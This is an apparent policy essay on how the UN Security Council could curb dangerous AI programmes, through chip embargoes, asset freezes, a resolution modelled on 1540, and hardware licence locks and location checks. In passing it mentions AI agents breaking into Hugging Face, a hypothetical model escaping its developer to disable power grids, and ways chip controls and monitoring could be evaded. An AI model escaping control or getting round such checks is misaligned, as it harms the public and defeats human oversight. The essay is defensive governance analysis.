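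The computer and electronics pages of the UN Security Council's *Goods review list* (2002) somewhat resemble an early draft of an AI embargo. They cover lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), chip-design software, fast graphics processors, high-speed links between computers, "neural computers" of any speed, and other computers above 28,000 Mtops, or million theoretical operations a second. Two months earlier, the United States had raised one of its own computer control levels from 6,500 to 28,000 Mtops to match a level that exporting states had agreed, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2002). By the next year critics complained that Mtops no longer reflected how computers were developing, but the Congressional Research Service (2003) found no agreement on a replacement. The chips in the closed data centre exceed the 2002 limit by a factor of more than ten thousand.

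The way the list counted computing power would matter even more for AI. Under its rules, officials did not add up the power of processors connected by a local network, so a buyer could have ordered a thousand computers just below the limit and wired them together. An AI data centre works in roughly this way. The list covered some very fast links but exempted ordinary network equipment.

The Council revised the list within seven months. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme* (2002), it adopted Resolution 1454 by 13 votes to none, with Russia and Syria abstaining. The Council changed the list's chemical, biological and missile sections and requested estimates of how much of certain chemicals and medicines Iraq normally consumed. Such estimates let officials treat an order for a hospital differently from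 one fifty times as large. The UN Security Council's *S/RES/1454 (2002)* (2002) also committed members to a thorough review after 90 days, another within 180 days, and regular reviews after that.

The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran its own licensed route for buying controlled nuclear and dual-use goods, called the procurement channel. Under resolution 2231, a state that wanted to sell Iran such goods sent a proposal to the Council, which passed it to a working group of the parties to the deal. The group had to reach a consensus within 20 working days, or 30 if a member asked for more time. Its recommendation then stood unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. Exporters could check how Iran used dual-use goods after delivery, and the IAEA could visit the places where Iran used the more sensitive ones. The channel closed in autumn 2025, regardless of whether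 the earlier sanctions validly returned, which is disputed.

### An AI embargo, clause by clause

Suppose the government with the closed data centre has ignored a Council order to stop and let inspectors in. It has 60,000 chips, has probably already broken the treaty limit of 10^26 operations, and now wants to train a model with ten times as many. An embargo on its programme might contain the following clauses. The figures are illustrative.

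| Clause | What states would have to prevent | Who would do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Supply of any chip above 10^14 operations a second, or of slower chips that together exceed 10^17 | Chip companies, server makers, distributors, customs |
| Chip-making tools | Supply of machines, materials and design software for making such chips | Toolmakers, export-licensing offices |
| Parts and repair | Supply of spare parts, software updates and servicing, inside or outside the country | Manufacturers, repair firms, visa offices |
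| Cloud access | Renting computing power to the target's AI programme or anyone acting for it | Cloud providers and resellers |
| Model weights | Transfer of unpublished frontier model weights, over a network or on a drive | AI developers, hosting companies |
| Staff and training | Working for, advising or training the staff of the programme | Employers, universities, immigration offices |
| Catch-all | Supply of anything else that the exporting state determines could help the programme | All of these |

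The chip clause has two limits because a single limit would repeat the mistake in the Goods Review List. With only the limit on each chip, the target could buy large numbers of slower ones. The second limit, equal to 100 of the chips in the example, covers everything that one buyer acquires, including through related companies. The drafters would also have to specify the type of operation, since the same chip can do far more calculations a second with short numbers than with long ones. Even then, 10^14 would cover some of the fastest gaming cards. A higher figure would exempt those cards but let the target buy thousands of useful chips without a licence. The clause is weakest after the first sale, when a dealer in a third country can resell the chips and the manufacturer may never find out.

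Chip-making tools are easier to define. The 2002 list covered lithography machines that use light with a wavelength below 350 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Today's leading machines use 13.5 nanometres, so the old limit would still cover them. It would also cover much older machines that make chips for cars and washing machines, which an AI embargo should probably exempt. This clause would take effect slowly, because a chip factory takes years to build and one that is already running can keep using the tools it has.

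A ban on parts and repair would wear down those factories, because lithography machines need specialists and replacement parts throughout their lives. It would do less damage to data centres, whose operators can take parts from broken machines, stockpile spares before the embargo and manage without software updates for a long time. Resolution 2270 supplies most of the wording needed, including language that would cover chips sent abroad for repair whether or not they change owner.

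Cloud access needs its own clause, since no goods cross a border when a customer in one country uses chips in another. Providers would have to find out who their large customers are and who owns them. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, a training run of 10^27 operations would cost about $1.4 billion. A provider would notice an order that large, but might not know that the start-up placing it was working for the embargoed programme. Smaller jobs, such as running a finished model or producing data to train another one, are easier to split among several providers under different names. A reporting rule with a low threshold would catch more of these jobs, but providers would have to collect information on thousands of innocent customers.

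The weights clause is the easiest to break. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, is a one-terabyte file, which takes a little over two hours to send over a fast office connection. Somebody can also carry it abroad on a drive. Resolution 2321 already treats travellers' luggage as cargo for inspection purposes, but a border guard would have to know what was on the drive. Enforcement would therefore depend mainly on developers protecting the file from thieves and disloyal employees. The target could also benefit from a model without the file, by putting millions of questions to it through an ordinary customer account and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The clause should therefore cover access to powerful models as well as transfer of the weights.

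An embargo can do almost nothing about weights that a developer has already published. People worldwide have copies, and the target can download one from a country that ignores the order, if it hasn't already done so. The Goods Review List dealt with the same problem in chemistry by exempting technical information in the public domain from review. Drafters of an AI embargo would probably have to exempt published weights too, and concentrate on the chips that the target needs to run the model or train it further. They could also forbid companies to customise the model for the target, which would at least deny the target expert help.

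A ban on working for the programme would cover foreign engineers, consultants and remote workers, and their employers and banks could often detect a breach. But much AI research is public, and a resolution cannot stop engineers from reading it. A teaching ban modelled on the one for North Korea would also punish students and refugees who may have no connection with their government. Limiting the teaching ban to people who are sponsored by the target state or work for a named developer would be fairer and easier to explain to universities, but it would still miss anyone who hid the connection.

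### Medicine and other civilian use

Hospitals use AI chips to analyse scans, and universities use them for weather forecasts and drug research. A hospital with 100 of the chips in the example would need almost 800 years to perform 10^27 operations, so a small order poses little danger in itself. But a government could take the chips from a thousand such hospitals in its country and put all 100,000 in one building.

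An exemption would therefore need a limit for the whole country as well as one for each buyer. Using consumption estimates like those in resolution 1454, experts could work out how many chips the target country's hospitals plausibly need, allow sales up to that number after a quick check, and send anything above it to the committee. Buyers would have to accept visits, as Iran did under the procurement channel, and account for the chips by serial number.

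In many cases, offering civilian users computing power in a foreign data centre would be safer. The provider could see roughly how much they were using and cut them off if the government took over their accounts. Some hospitals could not accept this because of patient privacy or poor internet connections, and the target state might not trust foreigners to keep its hospitals running during a political dispute. Those cases could go through a permit system like the one used for Iraq.

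Automatic approval after ten days would be risky, though. The rule protected Iraqi civilians from delay, but it worked because the UN had experts who could check contracts in time. No UN body has comparable experts on AI chips. Until one does, the committee could limit automatic approval to small orders and require explicit approval for large ones.

### A few suppliers, and Taiwan

An AI embargo would have a big advantage over most others because very few companies can make the equipment. The American company Nvidia designs many of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and South Korean and American companies make the special memory they need. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, and Japanese companies are important suppliers of other tools and chemicals. If these companies' governments enforced the order strictly,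 the target could buy few of the best new chips, whatever most other UN members did.

The same governments would carry most of the costs, though a resolution can protect their companies from lawsuits. In resolution 2270 the Council stressed that states should ensure that neither North Korea nor sanctioned companies could claim damages for contracts the sanctions had blocked. A chip maker with billions of dollars in prepaid orders would want the same protection.

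Suppliers could also prepare earlier, through their contracts. Resolution 1887, printed in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, encourages states to sell nuclear equipment only on condition that they may demand it back if the buyer breaks or withdraws from its safeguards agreement. Chip exporters could insist on a similar right. A buyer that had already shut out inspectors would be unlikely to return its chips, but the condition would make it harder for the buyer to argue that later measures against those chips were unjustified.

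Taiwan is an awkward case because it has the most important chip factories, but the UN does not recognise it as a state. In 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and Taiwan has had no representation since. It is not a party to the UN Charter, so Article 25 does not bind it as a member. The sanctions committee could not easily write to its government, since Beijing would object to any exchange that treated Taiwan as a country.

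In practice Taiwan has often followed UN sanctions under its own law, and in 2017 it banned all trade with North Korea. It would have good reasons to do so again, because it depends on the United States for its defence and on American and Dutch tools for its chip factories. American export rules already cover some chips made in Taiwan because American technology goes into them. The order would therefore probably take effect through Taipei's own export controls and pressure from Washington. UN investigators might still have trouble getting records from the company that made the chips.

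Chip production inside the target state is a bigger gap. The Council could order the state to stop making advanced chips, as it ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, but no exporter or customs office could enforce that. Only the clauses on tools, materials and repair would put pressure on the factories. A state without a chip industry would take many years to build one under an embargo, but China already has factories, engineers and a large home market, and it could veto the resolution.

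### How much time an embargo buys

The formula for the size of a training run can be turned round to find the number of chips:

number of chips = operations ÷ (speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time in seconds)

A run of 10^27 operations over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would need about 290,000 chips, if each has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and works at 40 per cent of it. At the earlier price of $30,000 each, the chips would cost around $8.7 billion. If the embargo limited the target to 100,000 chips, the same run would take about 290 days. The table gives some other cases.

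| Chips available to the target | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|
| 290,000 | 100 days |
| 100,000 | 290 days |
| 100,000, plus 10,000 home-made chips a month at half the speed | about 240 days |
| 60,000 (the closed data centre) | about 480 days |
| 60,000, with 10 per cent failing each year and no replacements | about 520 days |

Holding the target to 100,000 chips instead of 290,000 would delay its run by about 190 days. The Council took almost that long to make its first binding demand on Iran. If the target used a similar period to buy chips and reached 290,000 before the vote, the chip clause would not delay this run at all. Supplier states can avoid this by suspending their own export licences as soon as inspectors report a refusal, which they can do without the Council's permission.

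The shortage of spare parts adds only about five weeks in the example, even with a fairly high failure rate. Home production removes about seven weeks of the delay, although the chips are slow and arrive gradually. In each case the total still rises every day, and the state eventually reaches 10^27 unless something else stops it. An embargo would be more effective against a state with only 5,000 chips, which would need nearly 16 years to get there. Most governments are much closer to this position than to the one in the example.

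Researchers may also find ways to get the same results with fewer operations. If a new training method halved the compute the model needed, the target with 100,000 chips would finish in 145 days, and a limit fixed at 10^27 operations would miss some models as dangerous as those the drafters meant to cover. The committee would have to lower the thresholds as methods improved, whereas exporters have usually raised theirs as faster computers became common.

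A delay is useful only if other governments use the time, for example to negotiate the inspectors' return, look for hidden sites, or improve their defences against whatever the model might do. The target's leaders might also decide that a model arriving a year late was no longer worth the cost, particularly if their rivals observed the same limit. If the rivals kept training larger models, the embargo would give the target another reason to hurry. Past embargoes have had mixed results, and chip smuggling would shorten all these delays.

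### Listing a developer

To cut off money, a sanctions committee has to list the people and companies it is targeting. In most sanctions regimes, any UN member state can propose a name, giving its reasons and enough detail to identify the person or company. The committee's chair then sends the proposal to the committee's members. In the committee on Islamic State and Al-Qaida, members normally have ten working days to object, and the name goes onto the list if nobody does. A member that wants more time can place a hold on the proposal.

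The Council can bypass the committee by putting names in an annex to a resolution. It did this in resolution 2321, which added eleven people and ten organisations to the North Korean list. A single elected member could have blocked those names in the committee, but not in the Council.

If a government runs the AI programme, the Council might be able to freeze its assets without naming each target. Resolution 2270 froze the foreign assets of any North Korean government or ruling-party body that a state determined was associated with the weapons programmes. An AI resolution could similarly freeze the assets of every state body involved in the prohibited programme. Governments would disagree about which ministries and universities belonged to it, but the freeze could start immediately.

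Suppose the committee lists the company that operates the closed data centre. The company still owns its property, but nobody abroad may pay it, move its money or let it use its assets. The definition in resolution 2270 includes "assets of every kind, whether tangible or intangible" that could be used to obtain funds, goods or services. A chip order waiting in a foreign warehouse would clearly count. Prepaid cloud credits would very likely count too, as would a copy of the company's model weights on a foreign server, since the company could sell access to the model. The server's host would have to deny the company access to that copy, but the freeze would not affect a second copy in the company's own country.

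The freeze also extends to companies that the listed developer owns or controls and to anyone acting on its behalf. American sanctions rules set the ownership threshold at 50 per cent, but Resolution 2270 gives no percentage, so lawyers would have to look at who really makes the decisions. A foreign investor would not have its own assets frozen merely for holding a tenth of the shares, but it could not put more money into the company and would have trouble receiving a dividend or selling its stake. If the committee listed the owner instead, the freeze would cover every company under that owner's control, even those that had nothing to do with AI.

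Banks would do much of the daily enforcement by checking customers and payments against the sanctions list. A developer can evade these checks by opening a company under a new name. To counter this tactic in North Korea's case, resolution 2270 directs the sanctions committee and its panel of experts to identify front companies and list them where appropriate. To cut off the banks that served North Korea's weapons programme, the Council also ordered states to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks within 90 days. These relationships provide the accounts through which a bank makes payments in other countries. Ending them for a large modern economy would stop payments for food and medicine as well as chips, so in an AI case the Council would more likely list one or two banks that had knowingly paid for the programme.

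The Council can also reach suppliers through their insurers and lenders. Resolution 2270 banned export credits, guarantees and insurance for trade that could contribute to North Korea's weapons programmes. Resolution 2321 extended the ban to all trade with the country unless the committee approved the support in advance. A narrower version for AI could forbid companies to insure or finance a banned programme's data centres and chip shipments. A smuggler might ship chips uninsured, but a company would struggle to find lenders for an uninsured data centre costing several billion dollars.

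Listed people and companies usually keep access to some money. Under resolution 1718, a state can release funds for food, rent, medical treatment, taxes and legal fees if it notifies the committee and the committee does not refuse within five working days. Larger unusual expenses need the committee's approval. An engineer on the list could pay the rent and hire a lawyer, which matters if the listing was a mistake. Getting off the list is harder to settle and has led to much litigation.

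Aid organisations have a broader exemption. In resolution 2664 of December 2022, adopted by 14 votes with India abstaining, the Council decided that payments, goods and services needed for timely humanitarian aid, or for other activities that support basic human needs, do not breach its asset freezes. The exemption covers UN agencies, the Red Cross, many other aid groups and those who work for them, and they do not need a sanctions committee's prior approval. It also applies to future freezes, so it would cover any freeze in an AI regime unless the Council expressly decided otherwise. For example, an aid agency could pay a sanctioned power company for a clinic's electricity.

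The exemption applies only to asset freezes, however, not to bans on selling particular goods. If the same agency wanted to send the clinic a server containing a banned AI chip, resolution 2664 would allow the payment but not the shipment. The drafters would therefore have to write the medical exemption into the embargo itself.

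## Binding rules for every state

Before anyone breaks a rule, the Council could order every government to control dangerous AI work on its own territory. Unlike an embargo, such an order would have no specific target, so members could support it without acting against an ally.

The precedent is resolution 1373, which the Council adopted unanimously seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime, deny terrorists shelter and freeze their assets, and it set no end date. Several of these duties came from a treaty that only four states had ratified at the time, so the Council in effect imposed them on all the others at once.

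### What resolution 1540 requires

In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that sold nuclear technology. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study from a Washington think tank, describes the weapons treaties of the time as a patchwork with different members and rules, while private brokers and shippers were increasingly supplying weapons programmes. The Council responded that April. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) gives every state three main duties:

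- It must not support non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- It must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, move or use these weapons, or to help or finance anyone who tries.
- It must control the weapons and "related materials" at home. This means keeping account of them, guarding them, policing borders and controlling exports, with checks on end users and penalties for violations.

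A non-state actor is an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The definition covers smugglers and rogue scientists as well as terrorists.

All three duties are binding, but the Council only "calls upon" states to report on their laws and, where necessary, to draw up lists of controlled goods. A state is therefore in breach if it has no law against private nuclear trafficking, but arguably not if it never reports. The laws must also be "appropriate" and "effective", and governments disagree about what those words mean.

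A Council committee monitors progress, and a group of experts helps it by recording each state's laws in a standard table called a matrix. States that need help drafting laws or training customs officers can ask the committee, which tries to find a donor. The experts have much less freedom than a sanctions regime's panel of experts. According to the Stimson Center, they have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted and may not tell a state directly how best to carry out the resolution.

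The resolution also contains no automatic penalty. If a state ignored it, the Council would have to decide separately to impose sanctions under Article 41, and it has never done this merely because a state's laws were weak. Russia wants to keep the committee's role modest. In February 2022 it warned against letting the committee become "an invigilator, controller or judge", according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022).

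### Twenty-two years of reports

By March 2026, 185 of the 193 member states had submitted a first report and 157 had named a contact person, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Follow-up has been more limited. The chair of the 1540 Committee counted 539 reports in August 2025, an average of fewer than three per reporting state over 21 years, and only two states had sent additional information in the latest reporting period. According to the United Nations' summary of the same briefing, there were 48 national plans for carrying out the resolution and 33 requests for assistance from 24 states.

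A report describes a government's laws but may say little about whether anyone enforces them. Some countries still lack the laws. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, says that six of the eleven members of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN have passed export-control laws. Liberia last submitted a report in 2013.

In March 2026 the committee had only six of its nine experts and, because of the dispute over chairmanships, no chair. Its members had failed to agree on a work programme for 2025 after six revisions. In 2011 the Council suggested that the committee consider writing a technical guide for governments, but the first one, on export controls, didn't come out until 2025. An AI committee working at that speed would publish its advice long after the technology had changed.

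The committee has time to improve. In 2022 the Council voted unanimously to extend the committee's mandate to 30 November 2032, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022). The committee must complete a full review of the resolution by December 2027 and another before the mandate ends.

Patchy compliance might matter less for large AI training runs than for weapons parts. A small workshop in almost any country can make centrifuge components, and Khan's network used a factory in Malaysia. But perhaps only a few dozen countries could host a data centre like the one in the example. If those countries had good laws, the lack of such laws elsewhere would do limited harm. The same reasoning does not apply to running a stolen model or retraining a published one, because both need far fewer chips.

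### AI that helps make a banned weapon

Resolution 1540 does not mention AI, but it may already cover some uses of it. A developer who knowingly helped a terrorist group design a pathogen would be giving the kind of assistance that every state must forbid. Punzi (2024) argues in *New technologies and AI* that an autonomous AI system also counts as a "means of delivery" if its makers designed it to deliver a banned weapon. The resolution's definition covers "unmanned systems" that are "specially designed for such use", which would include a drone built to spray nerve agent but not a farm drone running the same software.

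The resolution probably covers some dual-use AI, although Punzi thinks that it leaves such AI out because its provisions concern technology with a specific weapons purpose. The term "related materials" includes technology that "could be used" to design or produce a banned weapon, as long as an international arrangement or a national control list covers it. A government that put models for designing viruses on its control list would therefore have to guard them and control their export. Other states would not have to do the same, however, and a developer could move the weights to one of them. The Council could narrow this gap by ordering all states to list models that give substantial help with banned weapons, but someone would have to test models to decide which ones to list.

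Members have already disagreed over much smaller steps. How to refer to new technologies was one of the contentious points in the 2022 review, and the final recommendations were fairly general. UN officials are now doing quieter preparatory work. In June 2026 the disarmament office took part in a University of Warwick symposium on AI and other technologies under resolution 1540. It is also looking for partners and funding for an AI tool that would help national authorities recognise controlled goods.

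### AI that is dangerous in itself

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so resolution 1540 did not oblige any government to regulate them. The same would be true of a model that escaped its developer's control and disabled power grids.

Punzi discusses whether generative AI could become a weapon of mass destruction, mainly because it can spread propaganda and destabilise governments, and wants the Council to widen Resolution 1540. But calling AI a weapon of mass destruction would not bring it under the existing text. Datan (2005) points out in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the resolution does not use that phrase in any operational sense. It

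 names nuclear, chemical and biological weapons instead.

Nicolini's more recent study, *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI-enabled weapons such as the armed drones used in Libya in 2020. Nicolini proposes either amending resolution 1540 or adopting a new resolution on emerging technologies. For dangerous AI itself, a new resolution looks safer. Amending resolution 1540 would give members a chance to weaken rules on nuclear trafficking that they now accept, and its committee has no AI expertise that would justify the risk.

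### What an AI version could say

An AI resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would need at least a licensing rule, export controls, criminal penalties and a duty to report incidents.

Under the licensing rule, each state would require a permit for training runs above 10^25 operations and refuse permits above 10^26, the limit in the example. Regulators have some experience with the lower figure, because the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours on the chips in the example and would cost roughly $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, so the rule would not affect most universities and small firms. A company could still rent a third of the chips in each of three countries and stay below the threshold in each. The permit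 would therefore have to cover the whole model, wherever the company trained it, and regulators in different countries would have to compare records.

Export control is harder, for reasons that Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sets out in a journal published by the UN's crime research institute. A licensing officer normally looks at the item, its destination, its stated use and its user. With AI, the first three reveal less than usual:

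- **Item.** In 2020 the United States restricted certain software for analysing satellite and aerial images. Companies, including ride-hailing services, objected that its criteria merely described a widely used technique.
- **Destination.** A customer can use advanced chips through a cloud service without importing any.
- **Stated use.** A buyer can retrain a civilian model for military work. In one experiment, researchers adapted a daytime surveillance model to work at night using only a set of infrared images.

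Officers can then judge only the user, and Kim expects governments to disagree about users other than prominent terrorist organisations. Rival states could then use a rule against private misuse to restrict each other's companies. Limiting the number of chips sold to one buyer would avoid some of these disputes, because officers can count chips without judging anyone's motives.

The criminal law would need a precise offence. It would be unfair to charge an engineer with building "dangerous AI", because the engineer could not have known in advance which models a court would consider dangerous. An offence of training a model with more than 10^25 operations without a permit would be much clearer. Resolution 1540 also requires laws against accomplices and financiers, and an AI version could extend this to cloud providers that knowingly rented out chips for illegal training. A fine alone would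 probably not deter a company that had spent $1.8 billion on chips, so the penalties would have to include prison for managers or loss of the model.

A duty to report incidents would go beyond resolution 1540, under which states tell the 1540 committee about their laws but do not have to report a theft or an attempted attack. An AI resolution could require developers to tell their government within, say, three days when a system breaks out of its test environment or someone steals its weights. The government would then have to warn the states affected and inform the committee. Because developers would fear lawsuits and governments would fear embarrassment, the duty would work better if the first report stayed confidential and late reporting carried a heavier penalty than the incident itself.

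### A company with its government's consent

An AI resolution that copied the definition of a non-state actor from resolution 1540 could let a government exempt any company it liked. The definition excludes anyone acting under the lawful authority of a state, which in 2004 protected the contractors that build missiles and warheads for nuclear-armed governments. If the company that owns the closed data centre had a permit from its government for the forbidden run, it could claim to be acting under that authority and might not count as a non-state actor.

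The resolution does not explain how much state authority is enough. On a narrow reading, only work done on the state's behalf would count as under its authority, so a company training a model for its own profit would remain a non-state actor even if ministers approved. On a wide reading, a permit would be enough. A government with a profitable AI industry would surely prefer the wide reading, and a committee that works by consensus could not overrule that government.

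The duty to control related materials does not mention non-state actors, so it does not depend on how they are defined. An AI version would still oblige the government to make the company protect its weights and to control their export, but it would not stop the training run.

Drafters could solve the problem by requiring states to forbid the run to everyone, including their own ministries and armed forces, and barring governments from granting exceptions. National law would then bind the company whatever its government wanted, and a government that issued a permit would itself breach the resolution. However, this would be a general limit on what states may do with AI, imposed without a treaty, rather than a rule about private misuse. Governments would resist it much harder than they resisted resolution 1540.

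### Fifteen states making law for the rest

Resolution 1540 met strong objections. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, more than a third of UN members spoke in the Council's open debate on the draft on 22 April 2004. In *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation*, Iran's representative argued that the Charter had not made the Council a "global legislature". The objection was that fifteen governments were imposing permanent duties on every state. India asked who would monitor the monitors. Pakistan's ambassador, quoted by RFE/RL, said the threat was not imminent and that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes was not the right one to oversee non-proliferation.

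The sponsors replied that terrorists might exploit a gap in the law before a treaty could close it. The Council was faster than most treaty conferences. Arms Control Today reported that the United States took nearly three months to write its draft, three more to persuade the other permanent members and one to win over the ten elected members. Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for years and still not produced a treaty.

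The sponsors also made concessions, revising the draft three times and assuring members that each state would write its own legislation. The Pakistan Mission to the UN's *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* records that Pakistan still believed the Council "cannot legislate for the world", but the changes enabled it to vote in favour, and the resolution passed unanimously. Leaving the details to governments helped win that vote, but it is also one reason compliance has been so uneven.

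The unanimous vote of the Council's fifteen members did not mean that all other states consented, and Indonesia was still questioning the Council's lawmaking role in 2007. But India, Iran and Pakistan all submitted reports, which suggests that most critics accepted the rule even if they disliked how the Council had made it.

The same argument from urgency could be made for an AI resolution, and the incidents of 2026 would support it. Unanimity would be harder to repeat. In 2004 the permanent members wrote a rule for smugglers and terrorists that did not restrict their own arsenals. A licensing rule for large training runs would mainly affect companies in the United States and China, and the US government already opposes global rules on AI.

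## Switching off computing power, and the use of force

Laws and embargoes do little about chips that are already running. The government with the closed data centre can finish a forbidden training run without importing anything. To stop it, other states would have to withdraw services the programme depends on, disable the chips remotely, or damage them. The milder steps are joint technical measures, in which states and suppliers deny or disable chips, cloud services or models. The table lists these alongside the military options, from mildest to most severe.

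| Measure | Who holds the means | Role of the Council | Time to take effect | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End cloud accounts and model access | Cloud providers, AI developers | Order all states to make their companies do it | Minutes to days | Yes, if the provider keeps the data |
| End updates and repair | Makers of chips, servers and chip-making tools | The same order, for services | Months to years | Yes |
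| Let chip licences run out | Whoever holds the signing keys (nobody yet) | Order the key holders not to renew | Days to months | Yes, with a new licence |
| Inspect and seize cargo | Customs, airports, navies | Order inspections on land, permit them at sea | Days for each shipment | Yes, but seized chips lose value |
| Sabotage the site | Cyber and intelligence agencies of a few states | Permit willing states to act | Hours, after long preparation | Sometimes |
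| Bomb the site | A few armed forces | Permit willing states to act | Hours, after weeks of preparation | No |

### Ending accounts, access and repairs

A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account within minutes, but how quickly it carried out a Council order would depend on national law. US law may soon get stronger. A defence bill released on 8 December would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

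A case from India illustrates the effects of a sudden cut-off. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns a large stake. Microsoft then suspended the company's email and other services without notice. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. India had not joined the sanctions, so Nayara had a reasonable argument that it was being punished under foreign law. A Security Council order would weaken that argument because it would bind India too. But customers in other countries would still see how easily a foreign supplier could cut them off, and some would look for a domestic one.

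The closed data centre would keep running after a cloud cut-off, because its operator owns the chips. Its engineers would lose the foreign AI models that help them write code, but they could run published models on their own machines. Ending repairs would also do little in the short term. If suppliers withheld security fixes, hospitals and power companies using the same software would be exposed to criminals, so those fixes should probably continue.

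Cutting off accounts would work much better against the company that secretly rented chips in three countries. All three providers could stop its work the same day and keep the saved weights and billing records for investigators. The order should forbid them to delete anything, because a provider worried about its own liability might otherwise do so.

### Chips that need a licence

The operator of a data centre would have less room to resist if its chips needed regular permission to run. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include this idea, offline licensing, in their plan for a "pause button" on AI training. The basic scheme has four steps:

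1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, along with built-in software (firmware) that looks for a valid licence.
2. A licensing body issues a small file for that chip, with a digital signature that nobody else can produce. The file sets an expiry date or a maximum number of operations.
3. The chip checks the signature and runs until it has used up its allowance. It needs no internet connection, because the operator can bring the file in on a drive.
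4. After that, the chip refuses to work, or works very slowly, until it receives a new licence.

The length of the licence determines how much computing the operator can still do after the licensing body stops renewing it. The 60,000 chips in the example perform about 2 × 10^24 operations a day. With 90 days left on their licences, they could do about 1.9 × 10^26, almost twice the treaty limit. With 14 days left, they could do less than a third of the limit. A licence for a fixed number of operations would be stricter. An allowance of 10^25 operations for the whole site would run out in under five days at full speed. However, an honest operator would also need constant renewals.

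Who signs the licences is a harder question than how the chips check them. If one government held the key, it could switch off its rivals' chips during a trade dispute, so no rival would willingly buy them. The manufacturer could instead build chips that need signatures from, say, three of five governments. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, similarly suggest that rival states could share control of an off-switch. If governments cannot agree on an ordinary embargo, nothing happens to the target, whereas chips with expiring licences would stop working unless enough governments agreed to renew them.

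A treaty could require renewals to end as soon as a state turns inspectors away. Otherwise, the Council would have to order the key holders to stop signing, which would take as long as any other resolution.

Chips in hospitals and weather offices would need licences too, so the licensing body would have to know which chips belonged to whom. A mistake by that body could do far more damage than a badly drafted sanction. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. A licensing body with power over most of the world's AI chips would also be an obvious target for hackers.

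Tampering is the other big risk. The owner keeps the chips in its own building for years, so a state with good engineers could look for a way round the lock in private. Chips already sold have no such lock, and their owners would have to agree to install one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that owners could decline to update their firmware. They regard remote checks as immature and probably easy to get round unless inspectors know where the chips are. They would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access, but the government with the closed data centre has refused that access. Licence locks would therefore be most reliable in countries that cooperate, and would need to be in the chips long before a dispute began.

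### Location checks, and what exists in late 2026

A simpler device would only report roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and probably within 1,000, because signals travel more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip cannot seem closer unless its secret key leaks. Checks from several servers can often identify the country the chip is in.

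This would add little in the case of the closed data centre, whose location is already known, but it could help inspectors find buildings they do not know about. If 2,000 chips sold to a hospital chain stopped responding, inspectors would have a reason to visit the hospitals.

Location checks already exist in an early form. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described an optional software update that Nvidia had shown privately but not yet released. It uses signal delays to indicate which country a chip is working in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory checks, reports working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia has also announced monitoring software that data centre customers can choose to install, which reads data from the chips without changing how they work. In the same announcement, Nvidia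 stated that its chips have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

In the United States, a bill called the Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for chip exports. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows inspections of buildings, statements by companies or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who once designed chips, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that they could of course do it.

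The bill's chances improved in December 2026. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. The defence bill's text, released five days later, contains new requirements for companies to track their chips, Shepardson and Freifeld reported, and the House could vote on it within days. Companies have no such duty until both chambers pass the defence bill and the president signs it.

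Even then it might start slowly, because the version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, adds that it provides for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones, so a dishonest buyer could move chips before the auditors came. The clause also requires only a reliable way to check whether someone has diverted a chip, not a way to turn the chip off.

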